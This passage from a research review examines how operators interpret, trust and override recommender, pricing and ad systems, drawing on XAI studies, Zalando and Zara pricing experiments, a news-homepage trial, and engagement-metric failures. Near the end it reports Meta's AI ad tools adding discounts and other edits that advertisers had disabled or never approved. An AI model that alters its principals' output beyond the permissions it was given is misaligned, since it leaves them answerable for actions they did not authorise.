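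The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It therefore badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and participants had a chance to correct it. The results were as follows:

| Experiment | What was different | Did people who saw the formula correct this error less? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
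| 3 | Participants estimated every price before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | No special warning | Yes |
| 4 | A warning that the apartment was unusual | No clear difference |

People who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting what the model would do, so they understood it better. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model. They would have done better on ordinary apartments if they had accepted the model's figure.

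The researchers suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. The last two experiments fit this explanation, because an earlier look and a direct warning would both draw attention back to the apartments. It also fits that people who saw all eight inputs and their weights did worst in the first two experiments.

An operator's equivalent of the three-bathroom apartment might be a country where the $9.99 bundle sells extremely well because someone typed its price as $0.99. Anyone who looked at the price list would see the problem, but a marketer studying a radar chart might miss it. The marketers who asked for more information did need a margin of error to make sense of the uplift, but filters and extra columns could make an obvious fault harder to spot.

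### Newer evidence on explanations

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of 27 articles in which people chose between set options, sometimes with advice from an AI. People who had both the advice and an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 70th percentile of the unaided group. They did better than people who had the advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations, equivalent to a move from the 50th to the 54th percentile, so almost all of the benefit came from the advice itself.

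The extra gain from explanations was larger in studies with a high risk of bias (0.28) than in those with a low risk (0.05). When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no clear difference.

These averages measure overall accuracy, which can rise even when people catch fewer errors. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, and an explanation raises people's agreement with it from 80% to 90% when it is right and from 50% to 70% when it is wrong. If there are only two options, overall accuracy rises from 77% to 84%, but people catch 30% of the AI's errors instead of 50%. Such an explanation would make operators worse at their work if their main job is to notice when a system is failing.

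People are most likely to rely too much on an explanation when it is fluent. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies found that explanations in ordinary language cause over-reliance, because people believe those that sound plausible without checking their logic. The paper proposes offering such explanations mainly when a user's trust is low.

The best recent result for explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They saw an AI's answer either alone or with some kind of support:

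| Support | Agreed when the AI was right | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answers would have scored higher by copying them, but people who read the language model's explanations did better than the AI. The explanations helped them accept good answers and reject bad ones, which explanations in the older experiments had mostly failed to do.

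The task probably explains much of this. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, so a reader can find the flaw in a bad explanation. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people decided whether to agree with an AI about a claim, and some likewise found errors by comparing the AI's explanation with the evidence. On average, they reported using the explanations 55.5% of the time when the AI was right and 48.1% when it was wrong. They may have been discarding explanations that didn't fit the evidence, though the difference is small.

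A marketer can't check an uplift of 16% in this way. If a language model wrote an explanation beside the figure of how well the bandit had learned players' tastes, the marketer still couldn't tell from it whether the 16% was due to luck. The marketer could check the figure against a holdout. Without one, a better explanation would probably make the figure more persuasive without making it easier to verify.

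### Explanations of learned policies

Most of these experiments involved a model that makes predictions. A bandit also acts on its predictions, so it is a simple case of reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards what to do. Studies of more complex cases, usually games or simulated driving, have tested whether non-experts can understand what the software has learned.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people who watched software play a strategy game. One highlighted what the software focused on, and the other showed the future rewards it predicted as bars. Only people who saw both understood the software significantly better than people who saw neither. It is discouraging that the bars alone did not significantly improve understanding, because they are close to what a bandit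 dashboard displays.

Finding the cause of a failure seems harder still. In *ACTER* (2024), participants saw simulated car crashes with explanations of how different earlier actions could have prevented them. The explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures. The task required reasoning about long chains of actions, whereas each of a bandit's choices stands alone, so operators may find a bad offer easier to understand than a crash.

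People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its quality. In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), participants chose which of two explanations of a program's behaviour they found more helpful. False statements in the explanations did not affect their choices, even though participants could see what the program did next. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people tried to identify a program's goal. Their more confident answers were more often correct with one method of explanation but more often wrong with another. The bandit interviews are open to the same objection, since part of the evidence that the dashboard worked was that the marketers accepted the figures.

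*I Don't Think So* (2021) reports a more encouraging result from a task closer to an operator's, comparing two policies. The usual summaries show what each policy does in the most important situations, but two good policies often do the same thing there and so look identical. Participants did better when they were shown situations in which the policies disagreed. A bandit dashboard could similarly show which kinds of players get a different offer from the original, and what they spent. If the bandit gives 95% of players the original offer, the marketer would see that all the uplift comes from the other 5%.

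### Acting on a recommendation

Engineers also use "recommender system" for software that advises a person on a decision. Research on such systems often calls that person the operator, but the job differs from running a bandit. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) studied people who played a spacecraft commander deciding whether to land a probe on Mars. Situation awareness here means knowing the facts about the surroundings that matter to the decision, such as where the dust storms are.

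Participants saw six charts of a proposed landing path and made an initial decision, then made a final one after seeing the computer's advice. Some first saw the satellite positions, the weather and the angle of entry, while others saw only the charts. The study had two phases with 90 participants each. The computer was always right in the first phase, but only 60% of the time in the second, when it failed in certain weather.

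When the computer was wrong, people who had seen the background information were less likely to agree with it, but they still agreed in about 40% of cases. The information made the task more demanding. It didn't significantly change how much people said they trusted the computer, so a survey of trust would not have shown the improvement.

Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, compared this background information with a one-sentence explanation of the computer's advice. All 180 participants worked with the computer that was right 60% of the time. They made the correct decision in about 70% of cases with neither kind of help, and in about 80% with either or both. But people who had only the explanation were slightly more likely to switch to the computer's answer. The comparison is not clean, because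 the researchers took the background-information results from their earlier experiments instead of assigning everyone to groups at the same time.

In a game where a bandit chooses the offers, the commander is more like a player who sees an offer than like the marketer. The commander judges one piece of advice at a time and can reject it before anything happens, while the marketer judges thousands of choices after the bandit has made them. Participants also had six practice rounds in which they learned whether each decision was correct, which is feedback a marketer never gets on individual offers.

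For a marketer, the closest equivalent to the weather report is a list of events that could affect sales, such as a holiday, a price change or a fault on the payment page. Someone who already knows that most of the month's revenue came from a holiday sale should be slower to attribute that revenue to the bandit. The Mars experiments suggest showing this list before the headline figure, though the effect on operators is untested. Maher and colleagues' dashboard shows the uplift first, and all three marketers judged the bandit by that number alone.

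## Do operators improve results when they override the system?

An operator overrides a recommender system by replacing its choice with their own. A marketer who distrusts a bandit can force it to show everyone the $5 pack for a weekend, and a news editor can pin a story to the top of the homepage. Forcing the $5 pack may be a good idea if a popular streamer is about to feature it, because the bandit's log contains nothing about that. It is probably a bad idea if the marketer's only reason is that another pack has a low average, since the bandit may be showing that pack to the right players.

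Comparing overridden items with the rest can't show whether overrides help, because operators choose which items to override. Managers who cut the prices of coats that aren't selling will have weak sales on those coats even if every cut was wise. The most reliable method is to let managers make their overrides as usual and then block some of them at random. Most of the field evidence is about prices and stock, so it applies only indirectly to recommenders.

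### What operators know and where they go wrong

The main argument for overrides is that operators have information the software lacks. At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, each category manager follows a small part of the market, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and may see a trend before it appears in the sales data. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, add that managers pick the products where they expect to outperform the software. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) likewise credits buyers at a car-parts retailer with "private information" about how products will sell.

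Managers in government may have this advantage too. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) compared case lists drawn up by managers with lists generated by an algorithm in a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. The share of cases completed on time was five percentage points lower among analysts who worked from the algorithm's lists.

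But managers can also be overconfident, keep to rules they learned before the software arrived, or run out of time. In interviews, Zalando's category managers indicated that they distrusted the pricing software partly because they couldn't see how it worked. The average product category there contains about 39,000 products, so to keep the job manageable, managers set the same discount for a product in every country. The software sets a separate discount for each country, since a discount that is right for one may be larger than necessary in another.

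The same manager can make both well-informed and careless overrides, so the average effect of overrides is a poor guide to whether a company should allow a particular one.

### Price cuts at Zalando

Every week, Zalando's software forecasts demand for each product in each country at 15 discount levels. It then chooses the discounts that should bring the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers can override it, but only to lower a price further. Their overrides covered about 7% of prices and accounted for 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. Prices vary by country and over time but not by person, so the software tailors discounts to countries in the way a bandit tailors its choices to individual users.

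Huelden and colleagues, three of whom worked at Zalando, ran two experiments. In both, they sorted products into groups that shoppers would rarely substitute for one another, and randomly chose which groups to block overrides in. They also ranked the overrides by how the forecast profit margin at the manager's price compared with the margin at the software's price.

The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. To limit commercial risk, it included only the half of overrides with the worst forecasts. The managers didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't adjust their behaviour. The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every override in the chosen groups. The table shows how blocking changed the results for the affected products.

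| Overrides blocked | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse half, 12 countries | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| All, eight countries | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Worse half, eight countries | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Better half, eight countries | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

Profit could more than triple while revenue fell by 60% because the original profit was tiny. For example, if a shirt costs the company €24 in total, selling 100 at a manager's price of €25 brings in €2,500 of revenue and €100 of profit. Selling only 35 at the software's price of €34 reduces revenue to €1,190 but raises profit to €350. At Zalando, the managers' discounts in the 12-country experiment were even producing a loss on either the worse or the better half of the products.

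In the eight-country experiment, blocking every override did not significantly change profit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 29% fall to a 4% rise, so the overrides may well have been helping overall. Overrides with better forecasts clearly helped, since profit on those products fell by about a third when they were blocked. A company could therefore use the forecast to help screen overrides.

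The 237% figure is a poor estimate of what bad overrides usually cost. The worse half of overrides in the eight-country experiment corresponds to the whole sample in the 12-country one, yet blocking that half raised profit by only 11% (confidence interval −9% to +30%). Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the smaller sample, but that doesn't explain why the estimate was so much lower. The managers' discounts seem to have been much shallower in the eight-country experiment, judging by how much prices rose without them.

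Two weeks is also a short time to judge a price cut. Managers often cut prices because they expect to have too much stock, and a product that sells 65% fewer units will leave more stock to clear later. If Zalando then had to sell those leftovers at a loss, the cuts would look less harmful over a whole season.

Blocking overrides made prices vary more between countries, which supports the idea that uniform discounts were part of the problem. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the good overrides worked because of limits on the software, such as a maximum weekly price change. These limits protect the company from bad forecasts, but they also stop the software from making large, justified price cuts. A manager who knows that a style has gone out of fashion can exceed the limit.

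### Car parts, clearance sales and vending machines

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that when merchants at a retailer of replacement car parts overrode a data-driven tool, they reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Their overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the tool has years of sales data on old parts but little on new ones, so what merchants hear from suppliers and garages matters more for new parts.

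George Mason University's article suggests that the buyers could choose which products to stock and let the algorithm distribute them among the stores. The New York Times divides the work similarly on parts of its homepage. By the same reasoning, a marketer can probably contribute more when an offer is new to the bandit algorithm than after thousands of players have seen it.

Managers at the Spanish clothing chain Zara overrode its pricing software so often that the company lost some of the benefit it had expected. The software recommends prices for end-of-season sales, and in a 2008 pilot in two countries it increased sale revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced it more widely but left the final decision to each country's manager. The company expected managers to follow the recommendations because their bonuses depended on revenue.

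*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) analysed Zara's 2010 winter sales in 56 countries. Managers accepted 61.0% of the software's price recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46.4% in countries where franchisees did. Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving alone. The median recommended cut was zero, but the median cut managers chose was 19.9%.

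In these overrides, managers largely followed the rule they had used before the software arrived. They cut a price if the stock seemed likely to outlast the sale, or if they wanted to merge two price groups and have fewer prices to set. But selling everything doesn't necessarily bring in the most money. Suppose 100 coats remain, of which 60 would sell at €40 and all 100 at €20. The higher price brings in €2,400 and the lower one €2,000, but a manager who dislikes leftover stock will choose €20. In the Zara data, each extra week that the stock would last made an override about one percentage point more likely.

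Zara's managers had hundreds of prices to set each week. Each additional price group made an override 2.6 percentage points more likely in countries with Zara's own stores but 1.5 points less likely in franchise countries. Managers with a heavy workload may therefore either fall back on an old rule or let the software decide. If the franchise managers accepted more recommendations because they had no time to check them, they may have been overtrusting the system, even though this raised the acceptance rate, as Zara wanted.

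In 2011 Zara began using the software to show managers their revenue relative to the original value of the stock, which had no clear effect. In 2012 it added the previous year's figure, and acceptance of the software's recommendations in franchise countries rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries with Zara's own stores. The comparison with the previous year probably made the measure easier to understand.

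But Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this was not a randomised experiment. Acceptance rose most among the franchise managers who had previously accepted the fewest recommendations and fell among those who had accepted the most. Random variation could explain some of that pattern, because unusually low and high rates tend to move back towards the average.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied why managers overrode the software, but did not measure what each override cost. Acceptance and revenue both improved between 2010 and 2013, but other things may have changed too. The pilot is the strongest evidence that Zara's managers would have earned more by following the recommendations, but it can't show that every override was a mistake.

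Among these retail studies, the closest parallel to a bandit is an algorithm at a drinks vending-machine company in the Tokyo area, which automated experimenting with different products and advised the company's workers (HKUST, 2023). The workers had an incentive to increase sales but were unwilling to follow the advice. They gave the extra work as the main reason, according to a summary from HKUST (2022). Refusing advice for this reason is disuse, but it doesn't require distrust of the algorithm.

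In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi (2019) found that workers followed the advice more once the algorithm included their own sales forecasts. They may have trusted it more because they had contributed to it, or the advice may have moved closer to what they would have done anyway. In the second case, the higher acceptance doesn't show that the advice changed their decisions. Workers tended to use the algorithm for machines with volatile sales and avoid it for busy machines. This may have been sensible caution, since a bad product costs more in a busy machine, but it also meant they used the algorithm less where good advice would be worth most.

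### An editor against an algorithm

The most direct evidence about recommendation comes from a German news site with more than 20 million visitors a month. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024) compares articles chosen by the site's editors with personalised recommendations. An earlier version (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) describes the experiment in detail.

From December 2017 to May 2018, the site's software randomly assigned each visit to one of two versions of the homepage. In one version, editors arranged all the articles, usually about 80, and everyone saw the same order. In the other, the editors' top three articles stayed in place, and an algorithm filled the fourth position with the remaining article that the visitor seemed most likely to click, based on the visitor's past clicks and other readers' current interests. The algorithm could only promote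 articles that the editors had already chosen for the homepage.

Peukert and colleagues report that the algorithm did better on average, but the result depends on how they calculate the average. Across all visits, the fourth position received 1.1% fewer clicks when the algorithm filled it. When the researchers compared visits by the same reader, the algorithm's choices received about 4% more. This comparison leaves out people who visited only once, for whom the algorithm had no personal data. If the site had let the algorithm fill the position for every visitor, total clicks on it would probably have fallen slightly.

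The differences between situations are more useful to an operator than either average:

| Situation | Which choice received more clicks? |
|---|---|
| Reader with up to three earlier visits | The editor's |
| Reader with about five earlier visits | The algorithm's, by a small margin |
| Reader with 50 earlier visits | The algorithm's, by 18.5% |
| Reader with typical interests and little personal data | About equal |
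| Surprising political or sports news | The editor's, for stories on that subject |

The surprising news included developments in Germany's coalition talks and gold medals at the Winter Olympics. An editor can see at once that such stories matter, but the algorithm needs clicks to detect a change in interest. Carnegie Mellon University's summary, *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (2023), adds that experienced editors did better than less experienced ones.

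Peukert and colleagues calculated that the best combination of editors and algorithm could increase clicks by up to 13%, but they did not test it live. The results suggest showing the editor's choice to new visitors and during major news events, and personalising for regular readers at other times.

The editors in the experiment never saw what the algorithm had picked for a particular reader, so they could not review its choices and override the bad ones. The results show when each method works better, but not whether an editor could recognise a bad recommendation. A company could apply the rule for new visitors automatically, without anyone making judgements about individual readers.

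### What editors want besides clicks

Clicks were a reasonable measure for a site that depended on advertising, and its editors also followed them closely. But they are only a proxy for what an editor wants from a homepage. In the German experiment, personalisation also narrowed the range of subjects people read about, and the effect grew as they visited more often. An editor who thinks readers should see a variety of news might reject the algorithm even where it increases clicks.

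In *Designing What's News*, Schjøtt Hansen and Hartley (2021) followed a regional Danish news company from May 2019 to September 2020 as it developed a personalised homepage. The algorithm recommended articles that people with similar reading habits had read. Editors also wanted the articles to be timely, local and important to the public, but found it hard to turn these aims into rules.

On the old homepage, stories moved down as new ones arrived. A personalised page could show an old story at any time, so the system needed an expiry time for each story. An editor suggested that journalists set the number of hours a story would be relevant, but a data scientist worried that they would set long lifetimes to get more views. The data scientist proposed using reader traffic instead, but the editor objected that a report about a traffic jam might then stay up after the jam had cleared. Both objections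 were valid, and more data on clicks would not have settled the disagreement.

In a test, the system recommended a lot of sport to someone who had read a lot of it, though the company saw its mission as supporting local democracy. An editor suggested a filter to keep half of the content local. Such a filter is easy to write and check, but a report on a village fair counts as much towards the quota as a report on a school closure.

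The editors decided to keep control of the top positions for stories of general importance. The chief editor said, "I do not think we should make 1.1 million different editions". One editor gave the example of an incident at a school that might matter to schools across the region, including in places where the algorithm would not show the story. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, the editors said they would have to turn the algorithm off in such a crisis.

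Keeping the top positions gave editors control over stories that everyone should see, but they still would not be able to see the rest of each person's page. The chief editor asked how they could relate to the flow of news "if we cannot see what anyone is seeing". Editors can correct a shared homepage by looking at it, but with a million personal versions they have no single page to correct, so they have to make many of their decisions in advance, as rules that apply to everyone.

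Whether their rules reach the finished system depends on who designs it. At the first workshop in the Danish project, participants drew the planned system without any editors or journalists. When the researchers asked about this, someone added a sticky note marked "journalist" in the corner. Only two editors took part in the project to represent editorial judgement.

van Es and Nguyen (2026), in *Balancing Needs and Values*, found a similar imbalance at a leading Dutch news platform. Staff tended to give priority to technical features that served immediate business goals. The researchers attribute this to practical constraints, not to a lack of interest in other values, and also found that some staff had misconceptions about recommender systems.

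Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh (2026) point out in their handbook chapter, *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design*, that even a widely shared value can have several technical definitions. "Diversity", for instance, could mean a range of sources or a range of interpretations. They also note that individual journalists have little influence on the design of these tools unless their employer sets up a way for them to give feedback.

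These studies describe negotiations and don't show whether the editors' rules made readers better informed, but they explain why an experiment that counts only clicks can misjudge an override. Suppose an editor pins a report on a council budget, and clicks in that position fall by a fifth. The data show the lost clicks, but not how much it matters that more people have read about the budget. The company has to decide how many lost clicks it would accept for that, and an editor's judgement is relevant to this decision even if the algorithm predicts clicks better.

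### Why overtrust is harder to observe

Undertrust is better documented than overtrust in this research. Zara's managers rejected about half of the software's recommendations, and the vending-machine workers were reluctant to use theirs. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also cite a consumer electronics company whose experts were overriding an inventory tool more than 80% of the time after a year. The car-parts experiment shows that such overrides can reduce profit. But an override isn't always a sign of undertrust, because the better half of the overrides at Zalando increased profit.

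Overtrust leaves less evidence because it usually involves doing nothing. When a manager overrides a price, the company can record both the software's price and the manager's, but an accepted price looks the same in the record whether the manager checked it carefully or never looked at it. Similarly, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge that they couldn't tell from the Zara data whether managers who accepted a recommendation had changed their minds or had already planned to set that price.

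Blocking overrides at random doesn't solve this problem, because it can't test the cases where managers should have overridden the system but didn't. Suppose software sets 1,000 prices, of which 50 are wrong. Managers override 70 prices, including 20 of the wrong ones. The experiment can measure the effect of those 70 overrides, but it misses the 30 wrong prices that managers accepted. A reviewer who checked 100 of the 930 accepted prices at random would find only about three errors on average, and only if they could recognise them.

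During the German news experiment, a coding error stopped the algorithm from receiving new data about readers' interests from 1 January 2018, because someone had written 2017 into the program as the year. Over the next six days, the algorithm's choices received about 11% fewer clicks than the editors' choices, but nobody noticed the error. Claussen and colleagues could measure the damage because half of the comparison was still running without the algorithm. A record of overrides would not have shown the problem. The staff may have been on holiday or busy with other things, so their failure to notice the error doesn't prove that they trusted the algorithm too much.

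Laboratory researchers can observe overtrust more directly by deliberately giving people wrong advice, as in the Mars landing experiments. Companies have good reasons not to introduce errors into systems that serve real customers, so they tend to learn about overtrust from large, obvious failures, such as the case Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention in which pricing software listed thousands of products at £0.01. An operator's decision to accept a bandit algorithm that earns 3% less than the old default may never be documented, so the larger number of documented cases of undertrust doesn't show that undertrust is more common.

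## What goes wrong when operators misread the policy or its target?

Some failures are obvious, as when software prices thousands of products at £0.01, but operators more often misread a system that seems to be working normally. They may mistake the proxy metric for the goal and treat a rise in clicks or viewing time as proof that users are better off. They may assume that somebody intended whatever the policy does. They may also mistake a fault in the system for an ordinary bad week.

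Most of the documented cases come from Facebook, Instagram, Twitter (now X) and their advertisers. The platforms' operators were engineers and executives with far more data and training than a typical marketer, so lack of expertise can't fully explain their misreadings.

### How engagement can rise while users lose

Platforms can easily count how many items people view, but they rarely observe whether people were glad they did. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of how this can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

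The model divides each person into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and treats the thoughtful self's preferences as what the person really wants. The thoughtful self decides whether to open the app. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the person moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise, the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. Four quantities determine what happens:

- **Value (v̄)** is the average benefit of an item while the person is still interested.
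- **Span (q)** is the probability, after each item, that the person is still interested.
- **Moreishness (p)** is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self.
- **The outside option (W)** is the benefit of spending the same time on something else.

The person is interested in an average of 1/(1−q) items, each with a net benefit of v̄ − W. Impulse then carries them through an average of p/(1−p) further items, which bring no benefit and cost W each. For each visit, this gives:

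expected items viewed = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If the expected net benefit is negative, the person doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose a video is worth 2 units, the outside option is worth 1, and q is 0.8, so that people are interested in five videos on average. An operator then makes the selection more moreish without changing anything else:

| Moreishness | Videos viewed per visit | Net benefit per visit |
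|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the person stops visiting) | 0 |

As moreishness increases from 0 to 0.8, engagement rises by 80% and net benefit falls by 80%. A slight further increase makes the person quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness changes, engagement peaks where net benefit reaches zero. The operator would see a long run of successful changes, followed by a collapse they couldn't explain.

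If the operator had instead found videos that held people's genuine interest for longer, raising q to about 0.89 with no moreishness, people would also have viewed nine videos per visit, but the net benefit would have been 9 instead of 1. The operator can't distinguish these cases by visit length, and a well-run A/B test wouldn't help, because it would only measure that length more precisely.

Moreish content can still be good for people. If raising moreishness from 0 to 0.5 also raised the value of each video from 2 to 2.4, the net benefit would rise from 5 to 6. Engagement can also be misleading even when people aren't acting on impulse, for example when they sit through a long series of instructional videos because nobody offered them a short one.

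Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users to find out which case applies. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. A platform could also ask people how much they had wanted to view. At a moreishness of 0.8, users who had viewed nine videos would say they had wanted to view five. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so the researchers propose using surveys to check whether engagement is a safe target. Where it is, the software would continue to optimise engagement.

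The model can't show how common the problem is. It also assumes that people predict the value of a visit well enough to stay away when it isn't worthwhile, which may be too optimistic. But the platform experts in *Evaluating for the Long Term* reported a similar pattern in games, where aggressive monetisation raises revenue until players leave. A marketer whose bandit has learned to promote bundles that people buy on impulse could see revenue rise for months before customers leave.

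### What people click and what they say they want

In 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the site's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content" (quoted in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months*, 2022).

In 2018, Facebook gave its News Feed a new target called "meaningful social interactions", which was supposed to favour conversations between friends and family over passive viewing. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from leaked internal documents, that the software gave a post one point for a like, five for a simple reshare and 30 for a substantial comment. A post with 20 long, furious comments therefore earned more points from them than another post earned from 500 likes. Staff warned in the documents that misinformation and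 violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it spread better.

A former employee selected the documents, so they are better evidence that staff noticed the problem than of its size. But they do show that choosing a more thoughtful metric isn't enough. Facebook wanted friendly conversation and measured it by counting comments, but hostile comments counted as much as friendly ones.

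*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested Twitter's engagement metric against what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations.

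| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets also made people feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Twitter's tests had judged the ranking a success because it increased the time people spent on the site. A survey might also have reassured the company, because people liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall. The company would have had to look at political tweets separately to find that users thought the ranking made those worse.

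The researchers then used participants' answers to pick the ten tweets each person most wanted from the 20 or so available. These tweets contained less anger and less hostility between political sides. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. So what people say they want is also a proxy, and an operator who switched to it without checking could replace one problem with another. When the researchers broke ties between equally popular tweets by choosing the less hostile one, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

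The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one point in time. It doesn't show that the ranking changed anyone's politics. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political hostility after up to three months.

Platforms have since begun to collect more of this information. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes controls that Meta announced in October 2026, which let Facebook users describe their interests in their own words. Trattner points out that someone may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true, and that watch time alone can't reliably distinguish these reasons. Meta combines the descriptions with its existing signals,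 but it is unclear which prevail when a person asks for one thing and watches another. Operators could at least use such conflicts to find where engagement is a poor target.

### When nobody intended what the policy does

An operator can choose a sensible goal and still misread what the policy does to reach it. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an online ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and maths in 191 countries. They targeted men and women alike, but the ad reached over 20% more men. Women who saw it were more likely to click on it than men were, so a lack of interest doesn't explain the gap. Young women were shown the ad less because competition from other advertisers makes them more expensive to reach, and the software was designed to find the cheapest showings.

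Suppose, for example, that 5,000 showings to men are available at 1 cent each and 5,000 showings to women at 2 cents each (all figures invented), and the software buys the cheapest first.

| Budget | Showings to men | Showings to women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| $100 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 33% |
| $150 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |

*Discrimination through optimization* (2019) found that an ad's budget and content each skewed who saw it on Facebook, even when the advertiser had targeted a broad audience. Content matters because the platform predicts how relevant an ad is to each group, which also causes divergent delivery in A/B tests.

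An advertiser with a $100 budget might see that a third of the showings went to women and wrongly conclude that women don't want careers in science. The skew itself is easy to find because the platform reports gender. The advertiser could then compare the price of a showing and the click rate for each gender to judge whether cost or interest was the likely cause. Equal delivery would give each group about 3,333 showings. The total would fall by 11%, which the advertiser might well accept for a recruitment campaign.

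Facebook agreed in 2019 to stop US advertisers from targeting job, housing and credit ads by gender, so they can no longer correct a skew in those ads by running a separate campaign for women. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta built a system that compares the people who have seen a housing ad with the people eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to make the two groups more alike. Meta said it would extend the system to job and credit ads. Advertisers of other products still have to look for skews themselves.

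Twitter found that personalisation amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied, but it could not explain why. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), by researchers at the company and the University of Cambridge, used a long-running experiment in which nearly two million daily users received posts in reverse chronological order, without personalisation. The researchers compared how widely political posts spread among these users and among users with personalised feeds.

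This kind of control group is a large holdout, and without it Twitter would have had only competing anecdotes. But the experiment compared full personalisation with none, so it couldn't identify which part of the system caused the difference. The cause might have been how the software weighted replies, how politicians wrote or how their followers behaved. The policy's behaviour doesn't show that Twitter intended the difference, as critics could easily conclude. Nor does it show that the system was neutral, as Twitter's staff might have assumed because nobody had programmed it to favour a party.

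The site has changed a lot since then. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) examined X during the 2024 US presidential election using automated accounts that followed a few moderately partisan media outlets and politicians. The accounts' recommendations quickly filled with like-minded voices. The audit compared partisan accounts with politically balanced ones rather than with an unpersonalised feed, so it doesn't show whether the earlier skew persists.

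In 2026, Meta's AI ad tools offered customers discounts even when the advertiser had turned promotions off, according to *Meta’s AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) reports that agencies also complained of extra links, translations and AI-generated images in ads that they had never opted in to, and that one agency, Exverus, withdrew live ads. From 30 October, Meta's terms made advertisers solely responsible for such edits. An advertiser who checked only the settings page would have had no reason to suspect a discount, but could have found it by looking at the ad as customers saw it.

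### Faults that look like ordinary results

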